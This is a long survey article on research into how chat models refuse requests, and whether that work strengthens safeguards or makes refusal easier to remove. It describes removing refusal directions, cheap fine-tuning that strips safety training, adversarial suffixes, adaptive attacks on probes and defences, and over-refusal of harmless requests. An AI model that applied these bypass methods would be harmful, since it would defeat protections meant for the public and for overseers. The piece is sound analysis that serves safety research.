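# What research on refusal mechanisms has delivered for AI safeguards

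## The question and how to judge an answer

Chat models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini decline some requests, a behaviour researchers call refusal. Someone who asks for help building a weapon, for example, will usually get an apology and no instructions. Developers train models to refuse, and refusal is one of the main barriers to misuse. People can get past it with a jailbreak, an input that gets the model to give help its safeguards should have blocked. If they can download the model, they can also alter it until it stops refusing.

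Since 2024, researchers have studied the internals of chat models to find out how they represent harmful requests and what makes them refuse. A developer could use the findings to protect the refusal mechanism or to build an alarm based on it, and an attacker could use them to switch refusal off. The question is whether the research has produced defences that withstand attackers who adapt to them, or has mainly made refusal easier to remove.

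### How a model learns to refuse

A language model is first trained to predict text from a vast body of writing. This stage, the longest, gives the model broad knowledge, some of it dangerous, and does not aim to teach it to refuse anything. Developers train it to refuse later, in a stage called post-training.

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect prompts with good answers and adjust the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) so that it gives those answers a higher probability. For a prompt x and an answer made of words y₁ to yₙ, training minimises the sum of −log π(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁), where π is the probability the model gives to the next word. If some of the examples pair a harmful prompt with a polite refusal, the model learns to refuse. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier work in which using refusals for about 5% of the training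 examples was often enough to get safe answers to about 95% of toxic prompts.

A second stage, reinforcement learning, usually follows. The model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training strengthens whatever scored well. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI changed its reward for this stage. The older reward depended on whether the model had correctly refused, so the model learned to judge the user's apparent intent, which proved brittle. Given two requests for the same technical information about pyrotechnics, OpenAI's o3 model answered the neutrally worded one in full and refused the one that sounded slightly more suspicious. For GPT-5, OpenAI switched to a reward r = h × s, where h scores how helpful the answer is and s how well it keeps to the safety policy, both between 0 and 1. A plainly unsafe answer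 has s = 0 and gets no reward, however helpful it is, but a refusal that gives reasons and offers a safe alternative can still score well.

Refusal training also makes models refuse some harmless requests. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, attribute this to models learning to associate refusal with harmless phrases that happened to appear in harmful training prompts, and then refusing innocent questions that contain them. How often this happens depends on the training method. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained the same base models in three ways and tested each on 420 harmful prompts, most of them disguised with well-known jailbreaks. For Gemma-2-9B, a small open model from Google, the attack success rate (the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer) was 72% before any safety training and 31% after plain supervised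 fine-tuning. Adding written reasoning about why a request was safe or harmful lowered it to 7.9%. Preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, lowered it to zero. But the preference-trained model also refused 31.6% of benign prompts that merely looked dangerous, compared with 0.8% for the model trained on reasoning.

### Activations, directions and probes

A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token, each layer of the model computes a list of numbers called an activation, which has thousands of entries in a large model. An activation can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the list. Many researchers suspect that models represent concepts as directions in that space, so that moving a point in a particular direction makes it "more about" some concept.

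Finding a direction takes only arithmetic. Suppose a model represented each token with just two numbers, and a researcher recorded them at the end of six prompts. Three harmful prompts give (4, 1), (5, 3) and (6, 2), and three harmless ones give (1, 2), (2, 0) and (0, 1). The harmful mean is (5, 2) and the harmless mean is (1, 1), so the direction from harmless to harmful is the difference of means, (4, 1).

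A new prompt's score is the sum of its two numbers, each multiplied by the corresponding number in the direction. A prompt at (4, 2) scores 4×4 + 1×2 = 18, and one at (2, 3) scores 4×2 + 1×3 = 11. The point halfway between the two means, (3, 1.5), scores 13.5, which is a natural threshold. The rule flags the first prompt and passes the second.

This is already a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's activations. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) built similar probes to tell true statements from false ones, and turned the score into a probability with the logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). If we first subtract the threshold of 13.5 from each score, the two prompts above get probabilities of about 0.99 and 0.08. Probes are more often trained with logistic regression, which looks for the direction that best separates the labelled examples. Marks and Tegmark found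 that the difference of means was about as accurate, and that its direction had more influence on the model's behaviour. They tested this influence by altering activations, which led the model to treat false statements as true.

The idea of a probe is older than chat models. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared probes to thermometers placed throughout a network, which take readings without changing it. Probes measure whether information is present in a form that is easy to use. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion and the same file printed as raw computer code. Both contain the same information, but only the photograph lets a person quickly recognize the danger.

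A probe's accuracy is little evidence that it has found a cause of the model's behavior. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review of research on how neural networks compute their outputs, warn that a probe can succeed on activations that have no effect on the model's output. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) describes a probe that predicts from the activations whether a model will refuse, with over 95% accuracy on held-out data. Its positive examples were harmful prompts that the model had refused, and its negative examples were harmless prompts. In such data "harmful" and "about to be refused" always go together, so accuracy alone cannot show which of the two the probe detects. Nguyen and colleagues cite work which found that models can encode harmfulness and refusal separately, so a jailbreak might suppress the refusal and leave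 the recognition of harm in place, or the reverse.

Researchers have to change a direction to learn whether it affects a model's behavior. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) did this with 13 open chat models in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. When they removed one difference-of-means direction, the models largely stopped refusing, and when they added it, the models refused harmless requests too.

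### Understanding, monitoring and training

"Interpretability for safeguards" covers at least three activities, and success at one is weak evidence of success at the others.

Understanding the refusal mechanism means knowing which internal computations produce a refusal. By Sharkey and colleagues' definition, we understand a network's decisions if knowing the mechanism lets us predict its behaviour or achieve some other practical goal. By that standard, an attack that switches refusal off is quite strong evidence of understanding. A defence would be too, but the same knowledge may not yield both.

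Using activations as a signal requires much less. A probe that flags harmful requests has to be accurate on the traffic it processes, but it doesn't have to track the cause of refusal, or refusal at all. Its builders can treat the model's activations simply as useful data. If an activation classifier (a probe or similar classifier that runs on activations as a live safeguard) works well, that is good for safety, but it is weak evidence about whether the research into refusal directions was needed.

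The remaining activity is training against internal failures. Adversarial training means attacking a model during training and teaching it to behave well under the attack. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists more adversarial training among the ways to reduce attack success. In the internal version, the trainer disturbs the model's activations, either in addition to or instead of the prompt text. If jailbreaks work by weakening the refusal signal, the trainer can weaken that signal and train the model to refuse anyway. The trainer uses an understanding of how jailbreaks work to choose which disturbance to train against. If that understanding is wrong or incomplete, the model will be robust to a failure that attackers do not need to cause.

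### Who holds the weights

Looking inside a model takes access to the inside, and who has that access depends on how the developer releases the model.

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so an attacker has white-box access to every activation and can also change the model. Refusal removal edits the model or its activations so that it stops refusing, and harmful fine-tuning trains it further on examples that undo its safety training. Filters around the model offer no protection, since the user can choose not to run them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) argues that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo the safeguards of any model, so resistance to tampering can at best make the job burdensome. The developer also cannot take back a release, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists among the main difficulties with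 open weights. The report describes judging a release by its marginal risk, meaning the harm it adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already make possible, and notes that small increases can accumulate into a large one.

With a closed model, the provider has the advantage. Users have only black-box access through the provider's service, so they see answers or blocks, while the provider runs every computation and can monitor the model's activations. This monitoring takes little extra computation. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that having a second language model of comparable ability read all the traffic could double the cost of the service, whereas a probe reuses activations the model has already computed. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that Anthropic has put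 such a probe into a production-grade system that screens all traffic with little computation and escalates only suspicious exchanges. If someone finds a way through, the provider can retrain the probe, patch the model or withdraw it.

The settings overlap somewhat. Some providers let customers fine-tune a closed model through the service, and *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites work by Zhan and colleagues, who removed a closed model's safety training that way. The important difference is that the provider still held the weights and could withdraw fine-tuning access.

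*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) applies Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that defenders should assume the attacker knows how the defence works. A defender may still keep a small secret, such as a key, if it is easy to replace and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. A probe's trained weights seem easy to replace, since a provider can train another probe. But an attacker may be able to extract them through queries, because every blocked request reveals something about where the threshold lies. Only experiments can settle whether this makes a practical attack possible.

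### Why a list of old jailbreaks proves little

The obvious test of a safeguard, running known jailbreaks and counting how many succeed, gives a result that is easy to produce and compare but is weak evidence of security. Those jailbreaks are on the list because they worked against earlier models. Nobody designed them to defeat the new safeguard, whereas a real attacker who is blocked changes the attack.

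Tests should therefore use adaptive attacks. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a study of defences for image classifiers, defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is fully specified, using knowledge of that defence and restricted only by the threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can do. If the defenders then repair the defence, testing starts again.

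The reason, according to Carlini and colleagues, is that robustness is a negative goal. It means that no attack works, and an average over examples cannot establish that. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a test on a million random inputs has just under a 0.1% chance of finding the failure, but an attacker does not choose inputs at random. Carlini and colleagues accept that surviving the old attacks is necessary, but call an evaluation that stops there "of very limited utility".

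The advice dates from 2019, and much of the work on language models ignored it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and related attacks, adapting the attack to each defence. Attack success was above 90% against most of them, although most had originally been reported with rates near zero. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found a similar gap for prompt injection, where the attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that the model reads for a user. Defences with low attack success on a standard benchmark let through up to 50% of adaptive attacks. Likewise, the zero that Nguyen and colleagues measured for preference-trained Gemma is a result about a fixed set of prompts.

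A defence should not get credit in advance because its designers can explain it. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) examined an image-classifier defence whose designers had cited its interpretable internals as a sign of strength. The defence was only very slightly robust under adaptive attack, and the paper concludes that arguments from interpretability are "by no means a trustworthy signal of robustness". Image classifiers differ from chat models, but the same argument could be made for a safeguard built on refusal internals, and it should be treated with the same suspicion.

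Adaptive results are also hard to interpret for two reasons. First, language has no agreed boundary for an attack. Image researchers could settle on a maximum change to the pixels, but a person can type anything to a chat model, and somebody must then decide whether the answer was harmful. *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2025) argues that robustness problems have become harder to define, solve and evaluate with language models. Second, the results may not show how much effort an attack takes. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power and did not set out to measure how hard each defence was to break. That is a fair test of whether a defence is secure in principle, but a provider may reasonably care whether an attack takes an afternoon or several weeks of expert work. A safeguard that increases the time from an afternoon to several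 weeks is useful even if it has been broken.

### Four questions for every case

The cases differ in model, attacker and measure, so their headline numbers can't be compared directly. These questions apply to every case.

1. What did the safeguard or attack take from knowledge of refusal internals? Some methods depend on a specific finding about how refusal works. Others read activations without any theory of refusal, and might exist in the same form if nobody had ever found a refusal direction.

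2. What did it improve on? For an attack the measure is marginal uplift, what the method gives an attacker beyond what other available methods already gave. People could undo refusal by fine-tuning before 2024, so a new way to do it has to be cheaper, easier or less damaging to the model before it changes the risk. For a defence the rival is often an ordinary classifier that reads the text. Sharkey and colleagues set fair comparison with relevant baselines on real tasks as the highest bar for interpretability tools, and say that few evaluations attempt it.

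3. Did adaptive attackers test it? The answer should include who they were, what access they had, how long they tried and what counted as success. A defence that its own designers attacked for a week has weaker support than one that outsiders attacked for months with a reward on offer.

4. Is it in real use? A safeguard that guards live traffic has met constraints that a laboratory prototype can ignore, above all the false positive rate, the share of benign inputs it wrongly flags. With millions of users even a small rate means a great many annoyed people. Deployment shows that a provider found the safeguard affordable and useful, which is a different finding from robustness, and a widely used safeguard may still fall to a determined attacker.

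## The refusal direction as a test case for interpretability

Interpretability research tries to explain a neural network's behaviour through the computations inside it. One test of an explanation is whether researchers can use it to change the behaviour on purpose, and work on refusal passed that test early. Nina Panickssery proposed looking for a linear refusal direction in 2023, and Andy Arditi and Oscar Obeso published initial experiments on one Llama-2 model the same year. The 2024 paper by Arditi and colleagues, which Panickssery co-wrote, extended the idea to 13 open-weight models.

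### The 2024 experiment

The models came from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3) and had between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. Some developers had trained their models to refuse by supervised fine-tuning and others by preference optimisation, so a result common to all 13 was unlikely to be specific to one training method.

For each model, the researchers recorded activations at many points in the network on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. At each point, they took the difference between the two means as a candidate direction. Using another 32 instructions of each kind, they chose the candidate whose removal reduced refusals most, provided that adding it induced refusal and removing it hardly changed the model's responses to harmless requests. Since they chose the direction for its effects on these instructions, it needs to be tested on new ones.

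In the earlier model with two numbers per token, the direction from harmless to harmful is (4, 1) and the threshold score is 13.5. Removal subtracts the part of each activation that lies along this direction. It moves the flagged prompt from (4, 2) to about (−0.24, 0.94) and the passed prompt from (2, 3) to about (−0.59, 2.35). Both now score zero, so later layers can't distinguish them by this score, although the two points still differ. Addition instead adds the direction to each activation, which moves the passed prompt from (2, 3) to (6, 4) and raises its score from 11 to 28. If refusal depends on the score, removal should stop the model refusing and addition should make it refuse almost anything.

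Arditi and colleagues tested the effect of removing the refusal direction on 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark whose requests range from fraud to malware. Each answer got a refusal score of 1 if it contained any of a dozen stock phrases, such as "I cannot" or "As an AI", and a safety score of 1 if Llama Guard 2, a classifier from Meta, judged it harmless. The unaltered models refused nearly every request, and removal lowered both scores. For Llama-3 8B, the model for which they print exact values, the average refusal score fell from 0.95 to 0.01 and the average safety score from 0.97 to 0.15.

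In a test on 100 harmless instructions, adding the refusal direction to models' activations made them refuse requests they normally answered. Gemma 7B replied that the information could be dangerous when asked for three health benefits of yoga, and it called a request for a list of verbs "illegal and unethical".

Removing the refusal direction did little damage to general ability. Llama-3 70B went from 79.9% to 79.8% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and from 91.2% to 90.8% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The largest drop was 6.3 points, for Qwen 7B on GSM8K. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, fell by 1.0 to 5.9 points in all 13 models. This may be because the direction affects how a model handles loaded questions as well as whether it declines them. In one example, when asked why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships, the original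 Llama-3 8B disputed the premise, while the altered version offered reasons for a cover-up.

The researchers also checked whether removing the refusal direction merely blocked the words of a refusal. The altered Llama-3 8B still repeated its usual refusal sentence when asked, so the intervention had changed when the model refused.

The last experiment tested adversarial suffixes, strings of near-gibberish that make a model comply with a harmful request when an attacker adds them to it. The researchers ran 128 harmful instructions through the smallest Qwen model, each on its own, with an adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. The refusal direction was strongly present with the plain instructions and with the random suffix, but the adversarial suffix reduced it to about the level of harmless requests. The researchers then examined the eight attention heads (components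 that move information between tokens) that contributed most to the direction. These heads normally attend to the harmful instruction, but with the adversarial suffix they attended to the suffix instead. This is a plausible mechanism for one attack, but Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence comes from one model and one suffix.

A less noticed result gives reason to doubt that refusal depends on this direction alone. The researchers also tested the altered models on 159 requests from the HarmBench benchmark, with and without each model's default system prompt (developer instructions placed before the conversation). For Qwen 7B, the attack success rate was 79.2% with the prompt and 74.8% without. For Llama-2 70B, it was 4.4% with the prompt and 62.9% without. Llama-2's default prompt contains explicit safety guidelines, but the wording alone does not explain the gap, because the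 altered Qwen models kept complying when given the same text. Llama-2 seems able to follow safety instructions through some mechanism that removing the direction does not disable.

### Why refusal is convenient to study

Refusal is close to a yes-or-no behaviour, and it is usually clear from a model's first few words whether it is refusing. The Llama and Gemma models in the 2024 study typically began a refusal with "I cannot". A researcher can therefore estimate the chance of refusal from the probability of a few opening words, without generating the whole answer, and can compare many internal directions with little compute.

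Refusal is present in every mainstream chat model, so researchers can run an experiment designed for one model on another. Contrasting examples are easy to collect because people can label requests as harmful or harmless without knowing anything about the model's internal state. The effect of an intervention is also easy to see without a theory of the model's internals, for example, when a model starts explaining the dangers of yoga.

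Scoring refusal is mostly straightforward, but some answers are hard to classify. One altered model, asked for proof that the Earth is flat, explained that the Earth is round, which is neither a refusal nor harmful. Another opened with a stock refusal and then gave the harmful outline anyway. In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) found that the absence of refusal phrases was an unreliable sign of a successful jailbreak, and that Llama Guard often rated incoherent answers as low risk. They used a classifier that checks whether the answer does what the request asked. Studies that only count refusal phrases probably overstate how much harmful help a model gives after an intervention.

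### One direction or several

A difference of means yields one direction however many there are, so the method could not have shown that the refusal direction was unique. Arditi and colleagues (2024) called their result an existence proof and left better extraction methods to others. Wollschläger and colleagues looked for more directions in 2025, and Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, summarise the finding as refusal governed by "polyhedral concept cones". Such a cone contains every combination of a few basic directions with non-negative weights. If that is right, the difference of means found one of many refusal directions.

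In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) asked whether different reasons for refusing have different directions. They sorted requests from four public datasets into 11 categories. Six concerned safety or content policy, such as hate speech, help with crime and unqualified professional advice. One covered requests beyond the model's abilities, and another covered questions that treat it as a person. Two covered requests too incomplete or indeterminate to answer, and the last came from a test of exaggerated caution. For each category, they computed a direction from 32 requests that call for refusal and 32 benign ones, in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

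The 11 directions were clearly different. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at a right angle. In Gemma-2-9B, most pairs scored between 0.4 and 0.6, and several were close to zero. Chance differences between small samples can't explain this, since directions computed from separate samples of the same category typically had a similarity of 0.95 or more. The directions for safety refusals also clustered together, apart from those for refusals about missing information or ability.

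Pushing a model along any of these directions nevertheless had much the same effect. Joad and colleagues tested 100 harmful and 100 benign requests, chosen so that the unaltered model refused half of each. After a strong push along any of the 11 directions, Gemma refused at least 92% of the harmful requests and at least 93% of the benign ones. The researchers concluded that the directions act as a single control knob for refusal.

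That conclusion needs a qualification, because differences between directions are hard to see when a model refuses nearly everything. At a weaker setting, the share of benign requests that Gemma refused ranged from 47% for the incomplete-request direction to 100% for several of the safety directions. Joad and colleagues describe the non-safety directions as saturating "slightly more gradually", which seems to understate the difference at that setting. Their broader point still holds, because every direction raised wanted and unwanted refusals together, and none made the model better at telling the two apart when applied strongly.

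The directions differed most clearly in the wording of the refusals they produced. Pushing Gemma along the direction from questions that treat it as a person always produced refusals that cited its nature or limits as an AI, while the direction from requests for professional advice always produced refusals that cited safety or ethics. The pattern was weaker in the other two models. In Llama-3-8B, nine of the 11 directions produced mainly safety refusals, including some directions unrelated to safety.

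Removing the safety direction left more refusals in place than the 2024 result would suggest. Joad and colleagues report that it nearly eliminated safety refusals, but that models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the requests that were incomplete, indeterminate, unsupported or addressed to the model as a person. On a pooled test of requests that each model had refused, removing the same general safety direction made Gemma comply with only 1.8%, Qwen with 12.5% and Llama with 14.1%. Removing one direction computed from a mix of all 11 categories made them comply with 81.1%, 87.1% and 69.5%, respectively. The strong result for safety refusals and the weak pooled one are hard to reconcile. Joad and colleagues give more weight to the leftover refusals and to the broad effect of the mixed direction.

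One direction can therefore account for most refusals in these models, but researchers find different directions depending on the examples they use, and some refusals persist without the direction. Joad and colleagues explain the pattern with sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite each activation as a sum of a few learned components called features. The 11 categories shared a core of features and each added some of its own, so the 11 directions appear to be different mixtures of mostly shared features. Joad and colleagues also cite Prakash and colleagues (2026), who found refusal features that stay dormant until a researcher suppresses earlier ones. Such backup features would explain why some refusals persist.

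### Recognising harm and refusing

In both the 2024 design and the probe in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, the harmful examples were also the refused ones, so the 2024 direction might represent harmfulness, the decision to refuse, or a blend. Arditi and colleagues wrote that their directions could stand for concepts such as "harm" or "danger", and chose the name "refusal direction" to describe what the direction does.

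Andy Zou and colleagues reported in 2023 that adversarial suffixes barely alter a model's representation of harmfulness, whereas Arditi and colleagues saw an adversarial suffix suppress the refusal direction. These findings seem to conflict, but they can both be true if the model represents harmfulness and refusal separately and the suffix acts on refusal. Ifebi and colleagues credit Zhao and colleagues (2025) with the direct evidence for this separation, which consists of a harmfulness direction at the end of the user's instruction, a distinct refusal direction at the tokens that follow it, and causal tests in which jailbreaks affect the two differently.

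Yeo and colleagues reached a similar division with sparse autoencoders in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each of seven kinds of harmful request that the models usually refused, they found the 20 features with the most influence on refusal. Seven features in Gemma and ten in Llama appeared on all seven lists, and the researchers labelled these refusal features. They labelled the rest harm features, hypothesising that a feature specific to, say, violence represents that topic. To test whether harm features drive refusal features, they suppressed the harm features. Activation of the refusal features fell by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama, compared with 5% and 19% when they suppressed a random set of features 100 times larger.

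They then compared disguised harmful requests with plain versions of the same requests. The table shows how much activity fell when the requests were disguised.

| Model and outcome | Refusal features | Harm features |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, jailbreak succeeded | 73% | 49% |
| Gemma-2-2B, jailbreak failed | 18% | 30% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, jailbreak succeeded | 40% | 10% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, jailbreak failed | 10% | 5% |

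In Llama, successful jailbreaks reduced the refusal features and left the harm features mostly intact. In Gemma they reduced both, so the explanation that a jailbroken model recognises harm but fails to refuse fits Llama better than Gemma. The feature labels also depend on the method. Yeo and colleagues searched only among features that already pointed roughly along the refusal direction, and they acknowledge that this may have missed features relevant to harm.

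In the same study, the researchers also trained probes on plain harmful and harmless requests and tested them on jailbreaks that had succeeded. They counted a probe as correct if it classed these jailbreaks as harmless, since the model had answered them. In Llama, a probe that read only the refusal features got 66% right. An ordinary probe on the full activations got 3%, because it classed almost all the jailbreaks as harmful. The second probe looks more useful for monitoring, since it seems to have detected harm that the refusal mechanism let through. However, the test does not show how many harmless requests in similar disguise it would also have flagged.

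Ifebi and colleagues found the same split across languages. They translated 385 harmful requests, each paired with a similarly worded harmless one, into 17 other languages and ran them on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. With translation alone, the attack success rate on Llama-3.1-8B rose from about 8% in the languages with the most training data to over 70% in the two groups with the least. They also trained probes to separate the harmful requests from the harmless ones and measured the AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one. The AUC was at least 0.85 for every language group except the one with the least training data, including a group in which the models often complied with harmful requests. In the remaining group the probes did worse, and for Yoruba and Zulu they were close to chance in the late layers.

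This is suggestive evidence for recognition without refusal, but it has two weaknesses. First, as Sharkey and colleagues warn, a probe can find information that the model never uses. Second, the study counted any non-refusal as a success for the attacker, so the success rates overstate how much useful help the models gave.

### Why a causal handle is not an account of judgement

Removing the refusal direction shows that refusals depend on a signal, much as cutting the wire to a fire alarm's bell shows that the bell depends on the wire. Cutting the wire would not show whether the detector responds to smoke or heat. An account of how the model judges harm would likewise have to explain what in the request produces the signal, and when the signal fails to appear.

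Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, show how weakly that signal can depend on the content of a request. They posed 3,668 benchmark questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity to Llama-3.1-8B, each in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. The model refused some questions in most of ten open-ended attempts. When the same questions were multiple choice, it refused almost none of them and answered them correctly about as often as questions it never refused.

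The often-refused questions aligned less with the refusal direction when they were posed as multiple choice, although their subject matter was the same. The cosine similarity between the activations and the direction was 0.11 to 0.12 in the open-ended form and 0.035 to 0.038 as multiple choice, compared with about 0.03 for ordinary benign prompts. Disabling the attention heads that did most to select the answer letter raised the probability of starting a refusal from under 1% to about 5%. This is causal evidence that choosing a letter competes with refusing, though the effect is modest, and a second model, Qwen3-8B, showed only weak signs of the same pattern.

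The direction's strength depends on the language and the answer format of a request as well as its subject, so it can't be a gauge of how dangerous the request is. Knowing the direction wasn't enough to predict these failures. Researchers found them by trying new kinds of input and measuring afterwards. By Sharkey and colleagues' definition of understanding, the work has been much more successful in practical use than in prediction.

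Refusal training does not seem to create the whole signal either. Arditi and colleagues compared chat models with their base versions, the models before any training to follow instructions or refuse. In the four pairs they examined, harmful requests activated the refusal direction in the base model much as they did in the chat model. They inferred that safety training connects refusal to a representation the model already has. If so, the judgement of harm depends largely on what the model learned from predicting text, and studies of the direction examine only what happens after that judgement.

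The refusal direction can be useful even without an explanation of how refusal works. Others used it to strip refusal from open models, and it gave designers of training defences a specific failure to train against. Whether it influenced the probes that companies now run is disputed.

### From refusal to deception

Some of the hope for this work is that the same methods might expose a model that deceives its users. Refusal is a favourable case for them because developers train it deliberately, reward it across many topics, and typically get a short, recognisable response. Such training could well produce a compact internal signal. No comparable training stage teaches deception as one uniform response, so there is less reason to expect a single direction for it. The 11 categories are another reason for caution, because even refusal turned out to have more parts once researchers separated the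 reasons for it.

The larger obstacle to finding a deception direction this way is labelling the examples. Researchers compute a refusal direction from requests the model refuses and requests it answers, and they can tell which is which by reading the responses. A deceptive answer is meant to look like an honest one, so labelling it requires knowing what the model represents as true and whether it was trying to mislead, which is what the method was supposed to reveal. Marks and Tegmark's probes for true and false statements provide part of this information, but a model can also state a falsehood because it is mistaken or because a user asked for fiction.

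Interventions on deception are harder to check than interventions on refusal. Suppose a researcher removes a candidate "deception direction" and the model's answers become more honest on a test set. The model may have stopped deceiving, or it may now deceive only in cases the test set doesn't cover. If a researcher removes the wrong direction for refusal, the mistake is obvious right away because the model keeps refusing.

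The work on refusal shows that a behaviour spanning many topics can depend on a single direction, which was not obvious beforehand. It is therefore reasonable to look for similarly simple mechanisms behind other behaviours, but one success is little evidence of how often this will work. The studies also covered only open-weight models with at most 72 billion parameters. Arditi and colleagues cautioned that their findings, even on refusal, might not extend to larger models or to the leading proprietary ones.

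## Refusal removal compared with harmful fine-tuning

In 2023, several groups showed that a small amount of harmful fine-tuning was enough to stop an open-weight model from refusing. The refusal-direction paper followed in 2024, so its method for removing refusal has to be compared with fine-tuning on cost, effort and the quality of the altered model.

### What fine-tuning could already do

In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat models, which had between 7 and 70 billion parameters. They used one graphics processor and spent less than $200, including the cost of generating training examples. Their method leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. This saves memory, and other people can apply the result to their own copy of the model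 as a small extra file.

The original 70B model refused 744 of 783 harmful questions, and the fine-tuned one refused five. A person read all the fine-tuned model's answers to catch refusals that a search for stock phrases would miss. Fine-tuning did not reduce general ability. Accuracy rose from 62% to 63% on MMLU, a knowledge test, and from 82% to 83% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Lermen and colleagues also checked whether a simple jailbreak would work as well as fine-tuning. With the jailbreak, the original models still refused 35% to 55% of the requests in an older benchmark, while the fine-tuned 7B and 70B models refused none.

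Yang and colleagues got similar results that year on smaller models with very few examples, according to Lermen and colleagues. Qi and colleagues did it without the weights, through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. They also found in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) that training on harmless, commonly used data weakened a model's refusals, though less than harmful data did. A company that adapts a model to its own business could therefore damage the safeguards by accident.

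The cost then fell quickly. In *Badllama 3*, Volkov (2024) removed the safety training of Llama 3 8B in five minutes for under $0.50, and that of Llama 3 70B in 45 minutes for under $2.50. He also removed it from the 8B model in half an hour on a free online service. He estimates that the same work took hundreds of processor-hours in 2022 and tens in 2023, although he extrapolated the 2022 figure from another team's training run.

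Later work extended these results to many more models. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) fine-tuned models from several major providers to near-maximum harmfulness scores, including closed models accessible only through a fine-tuning service. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering, nearly all forms of fine-tuning. The researchers scored answers from 0 to 1 for compliance, detail and persuasiveness, and discarded any altered model that had lost more than a tenth of its score on a hard knowledge test. Even so, every model reached at least 0.74 under the attack that worked best against it.

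That limit matters because fine-tuning can badly damage a model's capabilities. When Hossain and colleagues removed the limit and optimized only for harmful answers, Qwen3-8B complied with harmful requests, but its accuracy on the knowledge test fell from 59% to 18%.

### The two routes side by side

Refusal removal needs no training and no examples of harmful answers. Arditi and colleagues computed the refusal direction from requests alone. Harmful fine-tuning does need such answers, and writing or finding them is the part that takes some knowledge of the subject or a model that will supply them.

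Two later studies measured both effort and effect. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) presents software, built at the research organisation FAR.AI, that removes a model's safeguards by either method and tests the result. It reports that fine-tuning on 51 harmful requests with compliant answers was enough to remove the safeguards, and that refusal removal takes less computing and does less damage to the quality of answers to ordinary open-ended questions. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) measured refusal removal on Llama 3.1 8B with three sets of harmful requests.

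The table gives the published figures. A dash means the study did not measure that route. The last four rows give the change in percentage points from the unaltered model.

| Measure | Harmful fine-tuning | Refusal removal | Model, date and source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Under $200, including examples | – | Llama 2-Chat 70B, 2023, Lermen and colleagues |
| Cost | Under $2.50 of computing | – | Llama 3 70B, 2024, Volkov |
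| Cost | – | Under $5 of computing | A 70B model, 2024, Arditi and colleagues |
| Data | 51 harmful requests with answers | Harmful and harmless requests, no answers | Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, 2025, Dombrowski and colleagues |
| Harmful requests answered, by category | 91% to 100% | 80% to 100% | Llama 3 70B (unaltered: 6% to 40%), 2024, Volkov |
| Harmful requests answered, by category | 86% to 97% | 86% to 98% | Llama 3 8B (unaltered: 0% to 23%), 2024, Volkov |
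| Harmful requests answered, by benchmark | – | 85% to 97% | Llama 3.1 8B (unaltered: 5% to 13%), 2026, Kuo and colleagues |
| General knowledge | +2.0 | +0.6 | Llama 3 70B, 2024, Volkov |
| General knowledge | −0.6 | −2.0 | Llama 3 8B, 2024, Volkov |
| School mathematics | −4.6 | +0.9 | Llama 3 70B, 2024, Volkov |
| School mathematics | −8.3 | −4.5 | Llama 3 8B, 2024, Volkov |

The rows from Volkov are the most useful because he tested refusal removal and harmful fine-tuning on the same models with the same requests. The rows leave out requests for copyrighted text, where neither method made much difference. For refusal removal, he used altered weights that Arditi's team sent him. He warns that his success rate counts attempts to answer, so a model that produced nonsense could score well.

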